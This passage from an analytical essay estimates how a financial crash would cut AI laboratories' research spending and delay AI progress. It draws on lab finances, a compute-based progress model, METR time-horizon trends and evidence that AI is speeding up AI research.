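These costs suggest that a slump would cut AI research more than slumps usually cut research. Research budgets have been fairly steady partly because most of the money pays people, but AI research depends heavily on equipment, and spending on equipment rises and falls more with the economy. The prediction is an inference from how other companies behave, and nobody has tested it on AI developers.

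Suppose a slump leads companies to cut spending on research staff by 5% and spending on equipment by 30%. A traditional laboratory that spends 80% of its budget on staff and 20% on equipment would cut its total spending by 10%. An AI laboratory that spends 30% on staff and 70% on compute would cut its total by 22.5%, even though both apply the same percentage cuts to staff and equipment.

Rented compute is easier to cut than a research team, because a developer can let a short contract lapse and rent again a year later without recruiting or training anyone. Crouzet and Eberly's point that a company learns nothing about an idea by waiting still applies, but the same experiment may be cheaper next year if the price of compute falls.

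Staff costs may also be less steady than usual, because AI developers pay employees partly in shares. If the shares lose value, a company has to offer more cash or risk losing some of its researchers.

### What could protect AI research

Long contracts make some compute spending hard to cut. In October, Tully found that Anthropic could not cancel 70%, by value, of seven infrastructure deals worth $630 billion. It has to pay that share, about $441 billion, whether or not it uses the compute, so stopping experiments would save little and Anthropic would have good reason to keep running them.

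The same contracts would force deeper cuts elsewhere if revenue fell. If a laboratory spends 100, including 60 on compute it can't cancel, and then loses 20 of its income, it has to halve the remaining 40, which it spends on staff and short-term compute, unless it has savings. Anthropic had $5 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter, about half of its compute costs, so it could cut a good deal before reaching the compute under long contracts.

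Rivalry is another reason to keep spending. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's share prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless its AI can help build better AI. A company that believes this will probably cut research last. Barlevy's theory, in which rivalry makes firms put off research, fits this case poorly, because an AI developer that waits may never catch up. But a company that fears its rivals still needs the money to keep spending.

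Governments might replace some private money. In past recessions they have kept research funding about level on average, and a state-funded laboratory doesn't need to sell shares. Chinese companies' R&D kept growing through the 2008 crisis, but China's economy did too, so this is only weak evidence about Chinese AI developers today. MiniMax and Z.ai both turned to the Hong Kong stock market for money, so a fall in share prices could affect them as much as it would an American company.

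A laboratory whose compute budget fell by 30% could still buy as much compute as before if prices also fell by 30%. Prices would probably fall in a crash, because other companies use more than half of the world's AI compute and some of them would need less. Anthropic now pays significantly more for short-term compute than for compute under its long contracts, which suggests a shortage that a crash could end.

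But this would mainly help developers that had cash and were free to sign new contracts, since those bound by old contracts would keep paying the old price. AI chips also go out of date faster than the fibre left over from the telecoms crash, so the benefit might not last as long.

### Which laboratories would probably cut first

Start-ups seeking their first investors would probably suffer earliest, since early-stage venture deals fall most in recessions. Many of these start-ups would never open, so any count of cuts would miss the research they would have done. A start-up that had raised money just before the crash would be much safer.

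A crash would next reach research spending at loss-making developers with small reserves, because they depend on selling shares, as young technology companies did during the dot-com boom. Based on their 2025 figures, MiniMax and Z.ai fit this description better than OpenAI or Anthropic does, unless the Chinese government supports them. MiniMax and Z.ai both had revenue far below their costs and spent more on research compute than on anything else.

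How long OpenAI's money would last depends on how fast it wants to grow. TechCentral.ie put its underlying loss for 2025 at $8 billion, excluding accounting charges and pay in shares. If that were its yearly shortfall, the $122 billion it raised would last about 15 years. But You estimates that OpenAI's compute spending triples every year. If the shortfall tripled too, it would be $24 billion in 2026 and $72 billion in 2027, and the money would run out early in 2028. This calculation is too pessimistic because revenue is also growing, but it shows why a developer with a huge reserve might slow its growth long before the money ran out. According to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027, so a long slump in share prices could hurt the sale.

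Anthropic is better able to pay for its current research, but more of its future spending is fixed, and its income is less certain than its spending commitments. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). At the end of September, customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future revenue. If customers cut back, Anthropic would probably reduce short-term compute first, then hiring.

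The hyperscalers' own laboratories would probably be the last to cut spending, since the most profitable companies have kept their R&D steadiest. Size alone would not protect them, though. Lucent and Nortel were also large, and they made deep cuts when their customers stopped buying. Alphabet and Meta are less exposed to this risk because they earn most of their money from advertising. Nvidia is more like Lucent because it sells equipment to the companies doing the building, so research on new AI chips could fall even while research on AI models continued.

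Cuts at the hyperscalers would also affect other developers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply compute to Anthropic, and Amazon and Google own part of it. Payments to Microsoft made up close to half of OpenAI's 2025 costs. If the hyperscalers protected their own laboratories by no longer investing in other AI developers, their research budgets could stay steady while research elsewhere shrank.

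## How a fall in spending would affect AI progress

A cut in research spending slows AI progress if it makes later models less capable than they would have been. The delay is permanent only if developers don't catch up when funding recovers. Economists have long studied whether economies catch up after recessions, while researchers studying AI progress have mostly examined how closely it follows compute.

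### Whether economies make up lost research

A firm that postpones research in a slump catches up only if it later does more research than normal for a while. US business R&D did not return to its pre-2008 growth path until 2021, and Massari and Shadmani's estimates suggest that productivity never makes up what it loses in a slump.

Comin and Gertler (2006), in *Medium-Term Business Cycles*, explained how a short slump could do such lasting damage. In their model, firms develop new technologies through R&D and then spend more to adopt them. Both activities pay less when sales are weak, so firms do less of both, and productivity growth stays slow even after sales recover. They also looked at swings of up to 50 years in US data, most of which other studies treat as part of the trend, and found that R&D and productivity moved with output over these swings too.

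An economy can recover more easily from slow adoption than from lost R&D, because firms can later buy machines they put off buying, but not machines that nobody designed. Anzoategui, Comin and colleagues (2019) estimated a similar model on US data and concluded that the recession itself caused a significant part of the productivity slowdown after 2008, mainly because firms adopted technology more slowly. If so, much of the lost productivity growth was delayed rather than permanently lost.

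The economist John Fernald objects that US productivity growth had already slowed by about 2005, well before the crisis. The slowdown was largest in industries that make information technology or use a lot of it, which suggests that the easy gains from computers and the internet were running out.

This matters because economists measure the damage against a trend. Suppose productivity grew by 2% a year until 2004 and would have grown by 1% a year after that, with or without a crisis. Starting from 100 in 2008, it would reach 108 in 2016. If it reaches only 105, the crisis lowered it by 3%. An economist who assumed the 2% trend would continue would expect 117 and blame the crisis for a loss of 10%.

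Fernald's objection makes estimates of the national loss from a crisis very uncertain. But crises can still do harm, since the German firms that lost their bank patented less than other firms in the same economy. After a crash, AI forecasters could also misjudge its effect on AI progress if that progress had already begun to slow, or to speed up, for other reasons.

### A model of AI progress and compute

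*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) sets out a simple model of how AI progress depends on compute. It measures progress by time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with a success rate of 50%. An AI that completes half of the tasks that take a programmer an hour has a time horizon of about one hour. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled roughly every seven months.

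In the model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of algorithms A:

Y = F(AC)

Better algorithms therefore work like extra compute. If A doubles, a laboratory can train an equally capable model with half as much compute. This is algorithmic progress, and it comes from experiments, which use an amount of compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here dA/dt is the speed at which algorithms improve, and ∝ means "is proportional to". λ (lambda) measures how much faster they improve when laboratories run more experiments. β (beta) measures how much harder further improvements are to find as algorithms get better.

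Because improvements become harder to find, a fixed amount of experimental compute produces slower and slower progress. Algorithms keep improving at a steady percentage rate only if experimental compute keeps growing. In the long run:

Growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

If training compute and experimental compute grow at the same rate, it follows that:

Growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

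ε (epsilon) is the percentage increase in the time horizon from 1% more training compute. The growth rates are logarithmic, so going from 100 to 400 counts as twice as much growth as going from 100 to 200. Whitfill and colleagues treat ε, λ and β as constants, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

They estimate ε at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. On these figures, doubling training compute alone would lengthen the time horizon by 37%. Doubling experimental compute as well would eventually make algorithms 1.93 times as good, and the horizon would grow by 85% in total. So nearly half the benefit of extra compute comes through better algorithms.

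### Testing the model on two families of AI models

The history of AI can't confirm this model on its own. Compute and time horizons both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, and any two quantities that grow steadily will appear correlated. Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked at two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family includes models of several sizes, trained with much the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. If ε is constant, each doubling of compute should multiply the time horizon by a fixed factor.

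Whitfill and colleagues had 30 data points, each pairing a model with a benchmark, across a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute. A single value of ε explained 91% of the variation within each family and benchmark. The largest models did slightly worse than predicted, perhaps because Llama's developers trained every size on the same amount of text, so the ratio of training text to model size varied within the family. Correcting for this raised the share explained to 95%.

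The test covers only two families, and most of the time horizons are estimates from scores on other benchmarks. It also checks only the link between training compute and capability. It doesn't test the assumption that matters more for a crash, which is that algorithms improve only as fast as experimental compute allows. The paper's estimate of algorithmic progress, about 3.5-fold a year, is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2-fold to 37-fold.

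### How long a slowdown would delay AI

With a doubling time of seven months, the time horizon doubles 3.4 times in two years and becomes about 11 times as long. If compute grows at half its usual rate over those two years, the horizon doubles 1.7 times and becomes 3.3 times as long. It would have reached that length in one year at the usual rate, so the slowdown delays it by 12 months.

Time horizons have grown faster recently. *METR Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months for newer models, based on updated estimates from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. The exact horizons are uncertain, but the doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take on the test tasks and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%.

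At this faster pace, two normal years would make the horizon 116 times as long, and two years at half speed would make it 11 times as long. The delay is still 12 months, because two years at half speed produce one year of normal progress. But the shortfall in capability is larger. After the slowdown, the horizon is about a tenth of what it would have been, compared with about a third at the old pace.

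The faster pace is also a problem for the model. Compute and time horizons both grew about threefold a year until 2025. Horizons now grow about tenfold a year, so under the model compute should be growing about tenfold too. It probably isn't, since Josh You estimates that compute spending grows about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, and cheaper chips make up only part of the difference.

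Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures at about the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. Developers also began using more compute to run their models and more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. One explanation for the speedup is that developers found a better way to use compute. If it came partly from a one-time change like this, progress could slow even without a crash.

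Whitfill and colleagues also projected the effect of a slowdown in compute spending. They used OpenAI's 2025 forecasts, in which its spending grows at about the old rate until around 2028 and then more slowly. In this projection, AI with a 50% chance of completing a month-long task arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. If the required success rate is 80%, the delay is seven years. These dates assume the old seven-month doubling time, so they are probably too late, but the increase in the delay at the higher success rate is still informative.

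Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress they need happens after the slowdown begins. If growth halves at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 is delayed to 2030, and one due at the start of 2032 is delayed to 2036.

The delays could also be longer than the main estimates. The slightly weaker results of the largest models may mean that extra compute brings diminishing gains. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven.

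None of these projections includes a crash. Even if OpenAI spends as planned, AI progress would be considerably delayed compared with the old trend, and Epoch AI expects compute growth to slow anyway because bigger data centres take longer to build. It estimates that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. This would delay a trillion-dollar cluster of chips from about 2030 to 2035. Only delay beyond what is already expected would be due to a crash.

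### Why installed chips soften the blow

Progress in the model depends on a laboratory's total compute, which falls short of the plan by a much smaller percentage than its purchases do. If a laboratory with 100 units of compute plans to have 200 a year later but buys 70 units instead of 100, a 30% cut, its compute still grows by 70%. On the logarithmic scale this is 77% of the planned growth, which puts the laboratory about three months behind schedule.

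The table extends the example to three years for a laboratory that planned to double its compute every year and bought 50 units in the year before the crash. It assumes no chips wear out.

| Purchases after the crash | Compute after 1, 2 and 3 years | Delay after 1, 2 and 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| As planned | 200, 400, 800 | None |
| 30% below plan every year | 170, 310, 590 | 3, 4 and 5 months |
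| Flat at 50 units a year | 150, 200, 250 | 5, 12 and 20 months |
| None | 100, 100, 100 | 12, 24 and 36 months |

Keeping purchases flat delays a laboratory far more than letting them grow but stay 30% below plan. After three years of flat purchases, the laboratory is 20 months behind, even though it never cut its spending. A forecaster who looks only at whether spending falls could miss most of the delay.

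The last row is too pessimistic, because a laboratory that buys nothing can still run experiments on the chips it has. The table's formula describes the long run, when, after years, improvements have become so hard to find that a fixed amount of experimental compute produces almost no progress. If doubling the number of experiments doubles the speed at which algorithms improve (λ = 1), the laboratory would still make about 37% of its planned progress in the first year, 24% in the second and 18% in the third, so its delay after three years would be about 26 months instead of 36.

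Chips wear out or become obsolete, so a laboratory's existing stock offers less protection against a fall in spending. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* reports that AI data centres may have a useful life of only three to five years. If a laboratory loses a third of its chips every year, it has to buy 133 units to double its compute from 100 to 200 in a year. Buying 30% less leaves it with 160 units, which is 68% of the planned growth on a logarithmic scale, compared with 77% if no chips were lost. If it buys nothing, its compute falls to 67 units.

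A laboratory that loses customers can also switch compute from serving them to research. At Anthropic in 2025, moving half of the compute that served customers would have increased research compute by a third. A laboratory that doubles its compute every year takes about five months to grow that much. The laboratory could make this switch only once, and it would have to keep paying for the compute with less money coming in.

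Data centres under construction would also delay the effect of a fall in spending. Epoch AI estimates that a large data centre takes one to two years to build and a very large one takes two to three. If investors stopped funding new projects today but paid to finish those already under way, laboratories would keep receiving new compute for a year or more.

In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the long-run quality of a laboratory's algorithms depends on how much compute it has for experiments. If that compute returns to the level it would have reached without the fall in spending, the algorithms eventually catch up too, because the improvements the laboratory missed are easier to find than the ones beyond them. If compute only returns to its old growth rate, the laboratory stays the same number of months behind.

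### Whether AI can replace some of the compute

The most serious objection to these estimates is that AI may speed up AI research without extra compute. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that only compute limits algorithmic progress, and they say their forecasts apply only while that is roughly true. According to METR's *Notes*, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham summarised a newer paper in July 2026 that models how far AI could speed up AI research.

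An appendix to the 2025 paper tests the assumption by adding researchers' labour to the equation for algorithms. Labour accounts for about two-thirds of the research input and experimental compute for a third, and OpenAI's staff grew about 1.6-fold a year. With these figures, halving the growth of compute slows the time horizon's growth by about 45%, compared with 50% without labour, so including researchers changes the result little.

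AI systems that do research could make a much bigger difference, because their numbers can grow faster than those of human researchers. Using the same figures, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, total research labour, human and AI, would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year instead of 1.6-fold to keep progress at its old speed. Hiring people couldn't produce that much growth, but adding AI systems may.

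This calculation treats labour and compute as separate, but AI systems that do research also need chips. A laboratory that cuts its compute must either run fewer of these systems or take chips from its experiments. AI would therefore offset a crash most if it made each experiment more useful, for example by finding faulty code before a long training run or choosing better ideas to test. It would help less if it only produced more ideas that the laboratory lacked the compute to test.

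#### Evidence from Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The best evidence that AI already speeds up research comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's main finding that Anthropic's models have recently improved about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR thinks AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the extra speed.

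Suppose AI progress has doubled in speed, from 1 in 2025 to 2 now, and AI itself accounts for 60% of the increase. AI's work then contributes 0.6 and everything else contributes 1.4. If a crash halved the contribution from everything else to 0.7 and left AI's work unaffected, the speed would fall to 1.3, which is 35% slower than now but still faster than in 2025.

Outsiders can't check this evidence properly. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's compute also grew quickly over the same period, so it is hard to tell how much of the speed-up came from AI.

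That distinction matters to Anthropic's safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the policy has a threshold that is crossed if progress doubles in speed and automated research, rather than faster growth in compute, could plausibly be the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the parts of the report that Anthropic removed.

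The AI laboratory Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed one new AI model's unusually good results to more compute and investment, which fits Whitfill and colleagues' model well. But at the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

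The amount of code merged is an unreliable measure of research speed. Anthropic's staff and other contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI, but Thomas Kwa argues in a note listed by METR that this implies only that each researcher is plausibly more than twice as productive. If experiments are the bottleneck, overall progress would speed up by less than that.

#### Evidence from OpenAI's pretraining

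OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the loss of its models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of its own code. A model learns to predict text in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

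A sudden improvement like this could mean that AI had begun to find better training methods. *gw's Shortform* (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so when it solved the problem, it could apply two years of human research at once and use compute that had been unusable before. The timing fits, because OpenAI's president described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. If this is right, the fall in loss depended heavily on compute that OpenAI had already paid for, so it is little evidence of how OpenAI would cope without new compute.

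Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's models became far more useful in that time, mostly through reasoning and other training after pretraining. So a laboratory that can't improve its pretraining for a few years after a crash can still make a lot of progress.

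Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, among reasoning models anyone can download, those with equally good pretraining still improved over time, at about 52% of the speed of the best such models overall. The plausible range is 35% to 75%, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading laboratories. Developers have also been spending more compute on the later stages of training, so the result doesn't mean that half of AI progress needs no extra compute.

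Pretraining loss is also an incomplete measure of what a model can do, because it leaves out everything a model learns through reinforcement learning (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Two broader measures of capability show no change in trend corresponding to the fall in OpenAI's loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Capability itself is becoming harder to track, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). A slowdown after a crash may therefore take some time to notice.

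AI probably speeds up research at some laboratories, but nobody has shown how much of that gain would remain after a cut in compute. The delays in the table are therefore more likely too long than too short, at least for laboratories that use AI heavily in their research.

### What commentators expect from a crash

Commentators have predicted anything from almost no effect to a long delay. They disagree mostly about how long funding would stay low and how much progress depends on new compute.

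#### Little effect

*Bubble Politics*, an essay written soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, argues that AI progress would continue despite a crash. It accepts that laboratories would lose some staff and access to compute, but says that funding for the next few years of data centres is mostly committed. It adds that developers have arguably already arranged all the compute they need to build AI as capable as people.

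This argument holds only if suppliers deliver what they promised and laboratories can pay. Anthropic's long contracts support it, since the company can't cancel most of them. But a contract doesn't help if the laboratory or the company building the data centre goes bankrupt. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, existing commitments can't protect progress for long, because progress needs compute to keep growing. If the chips already on order are enough to build human-level AI, however, a crash after their delivery would come too late to matter much for that goal, but nobody knows how much compute is enough.

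#### A modest delay

An early forecast from 2024 was that a 50% fall in AI share prices might delay transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the whole economy, by a couple of years, because less investment would be available and start-ups without revenue would fail. In the forecast, a crash was also possible evidence that companies were adopting AI more slowly than investors had expected.

A crash can change forecasts of AI progress in two ways. Losing funding slows research, while bad news about adoption only changes what forecasters believe. If share prices fall because interest rates rise, forecasters learn little about AI and should adjust their forecasts only for the lost funding. If share prices fall because new models disappoint, progress had already slowed before the crash, as it had before the AI funding cuts of the 1970s.

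If a crash holds purchases moderately below plan for a year or two before they recover, the loss of money would likely delay AI progress by less than a year. In the table, purchases 30% below plan leave progress five months behind after three years. A two-year delay would require something closer to three years of flat purchases.

#### A long delay

The argument for a long delay is that AI has progressed because investors kept paying for more compute, so progress would slow for as long as they stopped. A long delay would require at least three years of weak investment, and AI's own research would have to contribute little. This conclusion follows naturally from Whitfill and colleagues' model, though they studied planned spending and did not forecast the effects of a crash.

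Transformer also expects a crash to delay most forecasts of human-level AI, because few of them allow for a fall in investment. But it adds that companies with enough money could buy compute very cheaply and perhaps speed up their own research. These sales would move chips between owners without adding to the world's total, but that may be enough to keep the best models improving. Suppose five laboratories have 100 units each, two of them fail, and the other three share their chips equally. Each survivor then has about 167 units, an increase that would take about nine months for a laboratory that doubles its compute every year. The field would lose two research teams and the different approaches they might have tried.

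The length of the crash matters most for the equipment that takes longest to build. A laboratory can rent chips almost immediately when its funding returns, if any are available. But if chip makers cancelled new factories during the crash, a chip shortage could last long after funding returns. Epoch AI estimates that a new factory for the most advanced chips takes four to five years to build.
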